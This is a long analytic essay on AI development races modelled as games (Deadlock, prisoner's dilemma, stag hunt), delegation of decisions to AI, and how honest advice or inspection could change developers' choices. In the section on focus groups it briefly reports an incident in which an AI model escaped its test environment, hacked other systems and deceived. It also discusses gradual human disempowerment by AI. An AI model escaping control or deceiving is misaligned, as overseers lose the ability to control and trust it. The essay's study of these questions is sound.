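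*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a similar route, in which each transfer of decisions to AI is reasonable but together the transfers weaken the institutions people use to change course. It adds that depending on AI is not enough to disempower people, since they routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the rules. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) expects competitors to outpace anyone who refuses to rely on AI, but it also describes the loss of control as a series of small decisions that each save time or money.

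In a sociological critique, *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička argues that Kulveit and colleagues include only feedback that makes the problem worse, and leave out the opposition that people would probably organise as they noticed what was happening. This objection is stronger against disempowerment through free choice than through competition, because a town that delegated by choice can reverse the decision when residents object. Voters in Tama City, near Tokyo, became less keen on an "AI mayor" over successive elections, and the candidate got only 516 votes in 2022, according to *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026). But delegation gets harder to reverse as the people who knew how to do the work leave.

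### Do people prefer to let AI decide?

Older research is mixed on whether people will rely on algorithms. According to *Liability Sharing and Staffing in AI-Assisted Online Medical Consultation* (2026), a 2015 study found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms do better than humans, while a 2019 study found that people prefer an algorithm's judgment under some conditions. Other work from 2019 found that people are more reluctant to use algorithms for subjective tasks.

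*When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) predicts that people will hand over more decisions as AI improves, until deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. An experiment in *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) suggests that better results may not be enough to make people hand over decisions. In groups of three, 243 participants traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each participant played one game with an AI adviser that recommended offers, one with a coach that commented on the player's own offers, and one with a delegate that could trade for them. The same model powered all three, and players could ignore it on any turn.

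Participants preferred the adviser (44%) to the delegate (19%), but groups' total gains rose significantly only when the delegate was available. The AI's proposals were better than the players' own in every version, but players with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them. In terms of the earlier example, most people still wanted human review even though it cost money and made the decisions worse. One stylised game cannot show how people would choose when their job or health was at stake.

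Some of this reluctance may come from not knowing how good AI is. In three studies with 1,025 people in total, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026, *Creative destruction*) had participants design computer games with an AI coding agent and sold the games to other participants. Games that the AI designed alone did better than those of amateurs and professional creatives, which the human designers had not expected. Buyers were not willing to pay more when told that a human had designed a game. If other markets are similar, more firms will want to delegate as they learn what AI can do, and customers will not reward firms that keep people doing the work.

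In a survey of 289 Americans in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), people who trusted AI more or expected to save money wanted more automation, while those who feared losing personal fulfilment wanted less. In written answers, participants were often happy for AI to do much of a task as long as they kept oversight or the final decision. These motives don't depend on competitors, but they favour partial delegation over full delegation.

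### A relief from responsibility

Delegation might also appeal to people who want to avoid blame. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested this with a game in which participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one cent for each point they reported. Cheating was easy and profitable. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, and others told a machine how to report them:

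| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Gave the machine exact rules | about 75% |
| Chose examples to train the machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

Participants cheated most when they could get the machine to lie without telling it to. In a second version with 801 people, those offered a machine could report for themselves instead. About half delegated, even though they had no rival. The share was about the same for all three methods, although Köbis and colleagues had expected the vaguer instructions to attract more people. So the chance to avoid responsibility strongly affected what people asked the machine to do, but apparently not whether they used one.

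Delegating to AI may not protect people from others' blame. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people judged an unfair division of money less acceptable when a machine made it on someone's behalf than when a human made it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) found that observers held a person more responsible for a harmful outcome when their teammate was an AI rather than another human. A manager who delegates to escape blame could therefore be making a mistake, and might stop after learning this.

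### Managers and offices without rivals

Surveys show what managers like about automation but do not cleanly separate preference from pressure. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about software that instructs, monitors or evaluates workers. In the United States, 90% of firms had adopted at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan. Some of these tools do not use AI.

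Among managers using the tools, 60% thought their decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. They would have reason to want these benefits even without competitors, though speed also helps beat a rival. The most common worry, reported by 28%, was unclear accountability for wrong decisions. Asking managers whether they would welcome a rule that made every competitor keep human reviewers would be a better test of motive.

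ITPro's *Swamped with decisions to make, managers turn to AI* describes a survey in which 92% of business leaders said that senior decisions had sped up over the past three years, and 27% used AI for hiring and firing. These figures are another sign of pressure, which could come from rivals or simply from too much work.

Few large firms have fully delegated important work to AI. HFS Research (2026) found that 7% of 505 executives at large firms reported that AI had high autonomy in critical workflows. Help Net Security's *The AI oversight paradox* describes companies adding human review because many managers doubt AI's output. Human review is worthwhile as long as errors are expensive, so these firms may be waiting for AI to improve.

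Government offices are a cleaner test of whether actors would delegate without competition. In *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, Will (2026) reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" in October 2026. The department has no competitor, and Rojas blamed a lack of staff and contract support. He wanted AI agents to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and constant monitoring, which is less than full delegation. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop.

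One official's comments about IT tasks can't represent a whole government, but the case shows that budget cuts can lead an office to delegate even without competition or enthusiasm for AI. Cuts make each remaining hour of staff time more valuable, including the hours spent on review. Suppose skipping review leads to errors that do 6 units of harm. If the staff time that review takes rises in value from 5 units to 7, an office with no rivals will delegate. More money for reviewers could reverse its choice, but a treaty with other countries would not.

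### Weapons, with and without a rival

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 39% of Americans supported their country developing autonomous AI weapons and 48% opposed it (Vigers and Lall, *American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*). Support rose to 53% and opposition fell to 32% when the survey asked about a scenario in which other nations had developed such weapons first. Gallup interviewed 3,128 adults (Axios, *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them*, 2025).

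At least 14% of Americans therefore seem to support these weapons only because of a rival. Not all of the other 39% favoured them for their own sake, since some probably had rivals in mind already and others may have wanted an advantage over countries without such weapons, as a dilemma-type actor would. Support for developing a weapon also doesn't imply support for using it. In a February 2026 poll of 1,976 American adults (ITIF, 2026), only 21% favoured deploying AI-controlled weapons, while 49% supported researching them without deploying them.

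In *AI on the Battlefield?*, an experiment with 2,500 Americans, support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when people learned that rivals or allies were developing them. But competition from other countries did not affect support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. Someone who wants both the weapons and the limits has roughly the preferences of a dilemma-type actor, and could accept a treaty.

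### Harm to people who are not players

Delegation that suits every firm can still be bad for the people it affects. Suppose the errors from delegation lead to a loss of 2 for each firm and another 7 for its job applicants. Both firms prefer delegating together (−2 each) to keeping reviewers (−5 each). But when the applicants' losses are included, the total loss per firm is 9 with delegation and 5 with review.

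Hiring software may already do this kind of damage. Shaping Tomorrow's *The Manager in the Machine* (2026) reports a Stanford study of 4 million applications that one company's algorithm screened for 156 employers. The researchers found clear racial disparities, which the company's own audits had missed because they covered only overall results. When many employers use the same algorithm, it can reject the same person at all of them, and the employers may not notice because each still fills its vacancies.

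Governments can harm citizens in the same way without any competition. From 2015 to 2019, Australia ran an automated scheme, known as Robodebt, to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients. It estimated their fortnightly earnings by averaging their yearly income, and sent debt notices with little human checking. Many of the debts did not exist, but recipients had to prove that the notices were wrong. The government expected the scheme to save money.

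Citizens might choose differently from their officials. Of 3,594 people surveyed in *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), 49% wanted their government to use less AI and 19% wanted it to use more. Workers also have limited influence. *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections*, by the trade union body TUAC, notes that 63% of firms say they consult workers about management software, but these firms mainly consult managers. It also cites evidence from Nordic countries that such software does less harm where workers have real influence over company decisions.

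Delegating to AI sometimes benefits others. In the chip-trading experiment, players who were not using the AI gained 21.6% more when others delegated to it, because the AI proposed trades that were better for both sides.

Where outsiders lose, making firms pay for the harm can change their incentives. If the firms in the example had to pay half of the applicants' losses, errors would cost each firm 5.5 and the Deadlock would become a prisoner's dilemma. The firms would then support a rule that made both keep reviewers. If they had to pay all of the losses, errors would cost each firm 9 and each would keep reviewers without a rule. This works only for harm that someone can trace and price. An applicant may never learn that an algorithm made the decision, and a court would struggle to price the slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

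## Why does learning what rivals want not change the choice, and what advice could?

Knowing what rivals intend is useful to an AI company deciding whether to slow or pause AI development only if it could change the company's choice. For a Deadlock-type actor it normally could not, because racing is the best choice whatever the rivals do. Other facts might still change the actor's mind, such as how dangerous AI is, what would be lost by delaying and who would enforce a slowdown.

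### What a fact is worth

The value of information is how much better someone expects to do by learning a fact before choosing. Let ω stand for the unknown fact, such as whether the rival will race, and let π(ω) be the probability of each possibility. Let u(a, ω) be the payoff from choice a when ω is true. Someone who must choose without knowing ω can expect at most

V₀ = maxₐ Σ π(ω) u(a, ω),

which is the best average payoff that any single choice offers. Someone who learns ω first can pick the best choice in each case, and expects

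V₁ = Σ π(ω) maxₐ u(a, ω).

The value of the information is V₁ − V₀. For a person deciding alone it is never negative, because they can ignore what they have learned.

Now let a* be a dominant choice, one that is best under every ω. A person who learns ω will always choose a*, so V₁ is the average payoff from a*. They could have chosen a* without learning ω, so V₀ is at least as high as V₁. Since V₁ is never lower than V₀, the two are equal and the information is worth nothing. An unreliable report is also worth nothing, because a* is still the best choice however the report shifts the probabilities. *Strategic Information Exchange* (2010) applies the same test to players who could trade information, and calls one player's knowledge valueless to another if it would not change the other's best action.

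The stag hunt has no dominant choice, so learning the rival's choice is valuable. Take R = 4, T = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, and let q be the chance that the rival restrains. Restraining is worth 4q on average, and racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), or 2 + q. A developer should therefore restrain only if q is above 2/3. At even odds, it races and expects 2.5. If it could learn the rival's choice first, it would match it, getting 4 half the time and 2 the other half, for an average of 3, which is 0.5 more than it expects without that knowledge.

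| Chance that the rival restrains | Best choice without knowing | Expected payoff without knowing | Expected payoff with knowledge | Value of knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Race | 2.1 | 2.2 | 0.1 |
| 50% | Race | 2.5 | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| 67% | Either | 2.67 | 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 90% | Restrain | 3.6 | 3.8 | 0.2 |

Information about a rival is worth most at the threshold, where the developer is least sure what to do, but it has to be reliable enough. If the rival is equally likely to race or restrain, an informant who is right 80% of the time is worth 0.2. One who is right 60% of the time is worth nothing, because a report that the rival will restrain would leave the developer only 60% sure of it, which is below the two-thirds threshold for choosing restraint.

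In Deadlock with the standard payoffs (T = 3, P = 2, R = 1, S = 0), a developer that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back expects 2.5 from racing. Learning the rival's choice before deciding would not raise that expected payoff, because the developer would race either way. *Simultaneous games with purchase of randomly supplied perfect information* (2020) models games in which a player can buy knowledge of the other's move, and a player in Deadlock would pay nothing for it.

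Information can hurt a player when others know that the player has it. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of games with a first-mover advantage, where seeing the first player's move hurts the second. Chicken is one such game. With T = 3, R = 2, S = 1 and P = 0, two players who cannot see each other's moves might each restrain half the time and average 1.5. If B knows that A will see its move before choosing, B races, and A does best to restrain and gets 1. An actor with a dominant choice cannot be hurt this way, because it does the same thing with or without the information, so its rival has no reason to behave differently.

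All this applies only to the choice between racing and restraint. A company that is certain to race may still benefit from knowing its rivals' plans when it decides how much to spend or what to build first.

### Why the prisoner's dilemma is different

Racing is also the dominant strategy in the prisoner's dilemma, so if two developers play once and cannot make an agreement, neither gains by learning the other's choice. But a developer may still want to know whether its rival would accept a binding treaty.

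Suppose a developer has the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs T = 3, R = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, so a treaty would raise its payoff by 1. Negotiating would lower its payoff by 0.3, and it thinks there is a 20% chance that the rival would sign. The expected gain from the treaty is only 0.2, so it does not negotiate. If it could first find out whether the rival would sign, it would negotiate only with a willing rival, and gain 0.7 in a fifth of cases. Knowing what the rival wants is therefore worth 0.14 to this developer. A Deadlock-type developer would be worse off under the treaty, so it would not negotiate whatever it learned about the rival.

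Repeated play gives the same contrast. Suppose each round counts 0.8 times as much as the one before, and the rival either always races or follows GRIM, which ends restraint for good once the other side races. The developer can follow GRIM itself or always race. Its total payoffs are:

| Game | Rival's strategy | Developer follows GRIM | Developer always races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | GRIM | 10 | 7 |
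| Prisoner's dilemma | Always race | 4 | 5 |
| Deadlock | GRIM | 5 | 11 |
| Deadlock | Always race | 8 | 10 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's better strategy depends on its rival's. It should start by restraining if it thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the rival follows GRIM, so better information about the rival could change its decision. In Deadlock, always racing is better whichever of the two strategies the rival follows. Even perfect trust would not change this, because the two players would each get 5 if both restrained and 10 if both raced.

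### A mediator who can only advise

A mediator can sometimes help players who would not cooperate unaided. *On the Value of Correlation* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2012) describes a trusted mediator that picks an outcome at random, using odds that everyone knows, and tells each player only the action recommended to it. The mediator cannot enforce these recommendations. If every player does best by following its recommendation when the others follow theirs, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium, an idea Robert Aumann introduced in 1974.

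Aumann's example, as adapted by Ashlagi and his co-authors, has payoffs ordered as in chicken, with T = 5, R = 4, S = 1 and P = 0. The mediator gives equal odds to three outcomes: both players restrain, only A races, or only B races. A player told to race knows that the other was told to restrain, so racing is best. A player told to restrain knows that the other is equally likely to have been told to race or restrain. Restraining then gives 4 or 1 and racing gives 5 or 0, and both average 2.5, so the player has no reason to disobey. The players' expected payoffs add up to 6.67, compared with at most 6 in any equilibrium without the mediator.

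The method cannot produce restraint in Deadlock. Let μ be the probability that the mediator gives to each outcome, with the player's own part written first. A player who hears "restrain" will obey only if

μ(restrain, restrain)(R − T) + μ(restrain, race)(S − P) ≥ 0.

Racing is dominant, so R − T and S − P are both negative. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the condition holds only if both probabilities are zero. The mediator can therefore never recommend restraint to either player, and the only correlated equilibrium is for both to race.

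The proof does not use the ranking of R and P, so it also covers the prisoner's dilemma, as *A Formalism for Quantum Games and an Application* (2008) points out. The two games differ when somebody can enforce an outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the players' payoffs total 2 with a mediator who only advises and 4 with one who can make both restrain. Ashlagi and colleagues use versions of the prisoner's dilemma to prove that the ratio of the second total to the first has no upper limit. In Deadlock with the standard payoffs, racing already gives the players a total of 4, which no enforcer could raise.

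Players could also let a mediator act for them. Suppose the mediator holds back for both players if both sign up, but races for a player who signs up alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, signing up doesn't lower a player's payoff if the rival stays out, and raises it from 1 to 2 if the rival joins. Two players in Deadlock would stay out, since signing up together would lower their payoffs from 2 to 1.

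### Taking turns, or paying a rival to stand aside

Two Deadlock players can still benefit from agreeing to take turns racing if T + S is greater than 2P. In the earlier example, where T = 10, P = 2 and S = 0, taking turns gives each player an average of 5 a round, compared with 2 if both always race.

The weak point of such an arrangement is the player whose turn it is to stand aside. If that player keeps to the deal, it gets S now, T in the next round and so on, which is worth (S + δT)/(1 − δ²), where δ is again the weight it gives to the next round. If it races and the arrangement then collapses, it gets P for ever, worth P/(1 − δ). It keeps to the deal if

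δ ≥ (P − S)/(T − P).

With T = 10, δ has to be at least 0.25, which is easy to satisfy. With the standard T = 3, it would have to be at least 2, which is impossible.

A side payment can achieve the same result in a single round. When T = 10, A can pay B up to 8 to stand aside without doing worse than in a joint race, and B will accept anything above 2. When T = 3, A would pay at most 1 and B still wants at least 2, so no deal is possible. For AI, a payment seems more practical than taking turns, because a developer can collect the money before it stands aside, whereas a developer that waits for its turn might never get it. Companies do something similar when one buys another or pays for a licence, though competition authorities may object.

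Somebody is always racing under either arrangement, so neither is a joint slowdown. The public gains only if a lone developer takes more care than two racing each other. Both arrangements also fail with believers, who want everyone to build. For them P is the highest payoff, so T + S is always less than 2P.

A joint halt lowers the players' combined payoff, so outsiders would have to pay for it. With the standard payoffs and a binding contract, people who feared the race could buy a halt for slightly more than 1 per developer, the difference between P and R. Without a contract, they would have to make restraint the better choice whatever the rival did, which costs slightly more than 2 per developer. Either payment is a good bargain if the race would harm outsiders by 10. But paying developers to stop would attract new ones who hoped for the same payment.

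### Do people in a Deadlock ignore their rivals?

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online as rival technology companies in a game whose rounds are a Deadlock. In every round, each player chose between safe and unsafe development. Unsafe development (racing) moved a company forward 1.5 steps instead of 1. The payoffs in each round were T = 2.4, P = 2, R = 1 and S = 0.6. A race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine.

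The company ahead at the end won 100 points, or each company won 50 if they tied. But a company that won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything it had earned. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum risk, p, of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players saw each other's past choices but not the current one.

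In theory, a player in a one-round Deadlock should make the same choice whatever the rival does. Yet the 338 players in the main analysis were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. In one version of the analysis, an unsafe move by the opponent more than doubled the odds that the player would make one in the next round.

This is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems, because the players' earnings depended on the whole race. Two players who always choose safe development each expect half the prize plus nine rounds at 1 point, or 59. Two who always choose unsafe development each expect (1 − p)(50 + 18), or 68(1 − p). Safety therefore pays jointly once p is above 13.2%. Fernández Domingos and Han also give the totals for a player who races against a safe opponent, 121.6(1 − p), and for the safe opponent, 5.4. Between two players who pick one course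 and keep to it, the three groups were in different games:

| Maximum risk | T | R | P | S | Game over the whole race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Deadlock |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 | 5.4 | Stag hunt |

At the two higher risks, a player has reason to care whether the opponent is being safe. The table leaves out players who change course, and they make it harder to keep choosing safety. A player who chooses unsafe development once against an opponent who is always safe finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, that one choice carries a risk of only 6.7%. When the maximum is 90%, it can even be better to stay slightly behind a reckless opponent, because only winners face the risk.

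The link with the opponent's last move also came from an unplanned analysis. In the preregistered model, which allows for some pairs being less safe than others throughout, the link was less than half as strong and narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers' two main predictions failed. Players were no safer at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and a test of their appetite for risk did not predict their choices. Players chose unsafe development in 64% of rounds at the lowest risk and in 56% at each of the others. So even where the whole race was a Deadlock, they held back about a third of the time, although it cost them money.

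The experiment suggests that, in real cases, what a company can usefully learn about its rivals depends on how far ahead it looks. Its situation may look like Deadlock from one quarter to the next, when faster development raises everyone's revenue, but like a stag hunt over ten years, when the accumulated risk matters.

### AI models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, put seven AI models through the two-player race in a study from August 2026. The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development over the first five rounds:

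| Player | Share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. The models also differed in whether they responded to their rivals. When the researchers trained a program to predict each player's next choice, the opponent's last move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for humans, 51% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 4% for GPT-5-nano. Claude Opus 5 almost always chose unsafe development when the maximum risk was low and almost never did when it was high. This roughly fits the payoffs, since two players earn more by always racing than by always being safe only when the maximum risk is 10%.

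A choice that fits the payoffs does not prove that the model calculated them. Pham and colleagues tested how well an eighth, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got expected payoffs right only 17% of the time. Several of the seven models that played were also small, cheap versions, so the results may be weak evidence about stronger models.

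In the models tested this way, unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points when the researchers changed one sentence in the instructions from the most cautious description of the company's executive to the most risk-seeking. A company that asks an AI model whether to race might therefore get advice that reflects the attitude to risk it wrote into the question. Among people, measured appetite for risk had almost no connection with how they played.

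### What an honest adviser could say

A Deadlock-type developer would not change its mind if an honest adviser, human or AI, reported that every rival was willing to stop. But the developer may prefer a joint race because of mistaken beliefs, and an adviser serving the developer's own aims could help by correcting them.

The most obvious advice that could change the choice concerns the risk of disaster. The developer in the earlier model values winning at 10, losing at −4, disaster at −90 and a world where nobody builds at 0. It prefers an even race to a joint halt when the risk is below 3.2%. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that the risk is 1% and a 30% chance that it is 5%. The average is 2.2%, so it would refuse a binding halt and expect 0.95 from the race. If an adviser could establish the true risk first, the developer would sign at 5% and avoid an expected loss of 1.65. Since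 there is a 30% chance of that, the advice is worth about 0.5 to the developer, while learning its rival's next move is worth nothing.

That figure depends on someone offering a halt. Without a treaty to sign, this developer would race whether the risk was 1% or 5%, since it would stop alongside a willing rival only at a risk above 10%. Advice about danger may therefore make a company willing to sign a treaty at a risk well below the level at which it would stop without one.

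Learning what a rival wants can matter if it provides evidence about the danger. Suppose the rival has run its own safety tests, and would call for a halt 90% of the time if the risk is 5% but only 20% of the time if it is 1%. After hearing such a call, the developer raises its estimate of the risk from 2.2% to 3.6% and should sign. The proof that a dominant choice makes information worthless still holds, because the call changes the developer's beliefs about its own payoffs. But a rival that wanted the field to itself might call for a halt without having found any danger. Similarly, a developer will learn nothing from an adviser who favours a slowdown if it expects that adviser to say "5%" whatever the evidence.

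An adviser could also correct mistakes about how much would be lost by waiting. A developer that values a world without advanced AI at −20, perhaps because that world would miss out on cures, prefers an even race at a risk of 10%. If it learned that narrower systems could supply many of those cures, it might raise that value to −5. It would then prefer a joint halt at any risk above 8.6%.

Details of the rules matter most to people who distrust the enforcer. An adviser could tell them what inspectors may look at, who can overrule the inspectors and when the inspectors' powers expire. An honest adviser also has to report any of these facts that are bad, which may leave people more opposed than before.

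### Why the danger does not move a successionist

For a successionist, who would accept AI replacing humanity, facts about the risk can be as useless as facts about rivals. In the earlier model, a developer that values disaster at 0 prefers an even race to a halt at any risk short of certainty, so by the same proof as before, learning the risk is worth nothing to it. If the successionist values replacement by AI at 10, the same as winning, an even race is worth 3 + 7p, where p is the risk of disaster. The race therefore becomes more attractive as p rises.

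A successionist who cares what kind of AI takes over is easier to advise. Evidence that a hurried race would produce a successor with no moral value could lower the value they assign to that outcome from 10 to far below zero, and the risk would then matter to them as it does to other people. Someone who would welcome any successor has no such belief to correct. An adviser could try to change that person's values, but it would be pursuing its own aims instead of the person's.

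### How far facts and arguments change minds

Most of the experiments measured how dangerous people think AI is, not how fast they want it built, and those views usually changed little. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports informal polls of about 570 Americans, who estimated, before and after reading one argument, the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity. In the main poll, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production produced much the same results as the real ones.

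A rise of 1.3 points would change the example developer's mind only if its initial estimate was between 1.9% and 3.2%. An honest adviser might not produce even that rise. In an early round of the polls, the researchers printed counterarguments under each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. Leaving out the counterarguments may make an adviser more persuasive, at the expense of honesty.

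Longer discussions may do more, at least with newcomers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard University. Soares argued there that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and Kestin raised objections. The average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and by 12 points among people who had heard only a little about the subject. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. The study had no comparison group, Soares was also the speaker, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject. Most of them already put the risk so high that a few more points would make little difference to what they wanted.

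People with settled and opposing views are harder to move. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an exchange among 22 forecasters and specialists. The sceptical group put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 0.12%, and the concerned group at 20%. Neither group moved far towards the other. In the earlier model, the lower estimate leads to Deadlock and the higher one to a stag hunt, so two people with these estimates could want the same things and still disagree about a treaty after many hours of honest discussion.

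However, evidence can sometimes shift firm beliefs. In a study summarised by the Science Media Centre, 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot. Their belief fell by 20% on average, and the change lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found 99% of a sample of the chatbot's claims true, but the researchers had told it to persuade people, so it was not an impartial adviser. Conspiracy theories also concern past events, and nobody can yet check a forecast about superintelligence in the same way.

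Events seem to persuade people better than predictions do. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that a message-testing firm held in July and August 2026. In the first round, participants heard that the heads of AI companies had themselves warned of catastrophe, which convinced liberals fairly well but not conservatives. In the second round, the firm replaced those warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Conservatives then took the danger more seriously. The firm also changed other parts of the script, so the incident may not explain the whole difference.

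In the first round, participants in these groups backed six specific measures, including government testing and a way to switch AI off in a crisis, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and likewise found that the risk to human existence was the least effective theme, while jobs and children were the most effective.

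The focus groups also suggest that the design of rules matters to people who distrust government. Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation", and some liberals doubted that officials would enforce the rules competently. Participants doubted promises that AI would rapidly improve health and longevity, so they probably thought they would lose little by waiting. Some conservative men worried that nothing would hold China back if the United States regulated itself, and most of them supported a binding international agreement.

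## How can an actor who wants to race be told from one who is afraid to stop?

Deadlock-type and dilemma-type developers both race, so nobody can tell them apart by watching what they build. If offered a slowdown that bound every competitor and that inspectors could check, the dilemma-type developer would accept and the Deadlock-type developer would refuse. But real offers are seldom that good, and a developer may refuse a poor one for many reasons. Scholars of the nuclear arms race faced the same difficulty with governments and disagreed about the answer.

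### The offer that separates them

Restraint here means slowing or pausing AI development, or limiting weapons in the historical cases. The table shows how an honest actor of each type would respond to three proposals. Believers, who want everyone to build, and competitors, whose first choice is to build alone, are both Deadlock types.

| Proposal | Believer | Competitor | Dilemma-type | Assurance-type |
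|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back while rivals stay free to race | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts if it trusts them |
| A law that stops only its rivals | Opposes | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| A checked slowdown that binds everyone | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Accepts |

Only the last proposal separates Deadlock-type actors from the rest. A company that says it cannot stop while China races is responding to the first proposal, and nearly any company could say the same.

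A refusal is stronger evidence that a developer is Deadlock-type when fewer dilemma-type developers would also refuse. Suppose an analyst initially thinks the two types are equally likely, and that a Deadlock-type developer refuses 95% of the time. If the offer is so vague that 60% of dilemma-type developers would also refuse it, a refusal raises the chance that the developer is Deadlock-type from 50% to only 61%. If the offer is binding and easy to check, so that only 10% of dilemma-type developers would refuse, the chance rises to 90%.

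Acceptance can be just as uninformative. Suppose 90% of dilemma-type developers would publicly welcome a slowdown, but so would 70% of Deadlock-type developers, because they lose nothing by doing so. A public welcome would then raise the chance that a developer is dilemma-type only from 50% to 56%.

### Signs that can mislead

**Support for universal rules.** A rule that binds everyone can still favour one actor. A freeze on the largest training runs would leave the leading developer in the lead. Suppose a Deadlock-type leader values an all-out race at 2, an even slowdown at 1 and a freeze that preserves its lead at 2.5. It will support the freeze. A dilemma-type laggard that values the race at 1, an even slowdown at 2 and being stuck in second place at 0.5 will oppose it. An observer who judged them by their support for the freeze would conclude that the leader is afraid to stop and the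 laggard wants to race, and would be wrong about both. War on the Rocks similarly describes American arms control policy as a search for treaties that would lock in American advantages. Amodei's call for all leading developers to slow down is support for a universal rule, but Karpf's complaint that the details suit Anthropic is a reason to discount it. A better test is whether the leader would also accept a version that let others catch up.

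An actor may even propose restraint hoping that its rival will refuse. On 21 July 1955, President Eisenhower proposed "Open Skies", under which the United States and the Soviet Union would photograph each other's territory from the air. According to War on the Rocks, the Americans stood to gain a great deal of intelligence from the plan, at a time when Soviet security depended on hiding Soviet weakness. If the Soviets refused, the Americans could claim a propaganda victory. Eisenhower made the offer about three weeks after the Secretary of Defense sent him the memorandum that Evangelista later used as evidence that the United States did not want a disarmament treaty.

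A conditional promise backed by a large enough deposit can separate the two types. Suppose each developer promises to hold back if all the others do, and loses its deposit if it then races. In the standard Deadlock payoffs, racing while the others hold back (T) is worth 3, everyone racing (P) is worth 2, and everyone holding back (R) is worth 1. A Deadlock-type developer that refuses to sign gets 2, because the arrangement lapses and everyone races. If it signs and cheats, it gets 3 minus the deposit. It will therefore sign and cheat if the deposit is below 1, and refuse to sign if the deposit is above 1. A dilemma-type developer, for whom R is 2 and P is 1, will sign and keep its word if the deposit is above 1, because cheating would then be worth less than 2.

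The size of the deposit matters little if the developer doesn't expect to have to keep its promise. For example, a company that is sure China won't stop risks almost nothing by promising to stop if China does. If there is only a 3% chance that every rival will sign, a Deadlock-type developer expects to lose at most 0.03 by signing, and a little good publicity could be worth more than that.

Oye writes that a firm can also make a promise costly by buying equipment or training staff that will be useful only while the agreement lasts. But this can leave the firm more exposed if its partner cheats, so a developer that refuses to invest this way may be afraid of its rivals rather than eager to race.

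**Acceptance of inspection.** A country that demands inspections may not be willing to undergo them. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors look for medium-range missiles anywhere at any time. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), American policymakers later concluded that they could not accept their own proposal because it would have let Soviet inspectors into sensitive American factories. Refusing inspection is also ambiguous, since a country may be hiding a forbidden weapon or only some other secret.

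**Private records.** Private records are probably the best evidence of what a government wanted, because officials have less reason to pose in a secret memorandum than in a speech. But they usually become available too late to help negotiators, and governments choose what to release. Evangelista reports that American officials refused in 1982 to declassify much of the Secretary of Defense's 1955 memorandum, and released it in full only after he made a formal request. His evidence was also weaker on the Soviet side, where his sources included the tape-recorded memories of Nikita Khrushchev, the former Soviet leader, and a memoir by a defector whose truthfulness critics had questioned on other matters.

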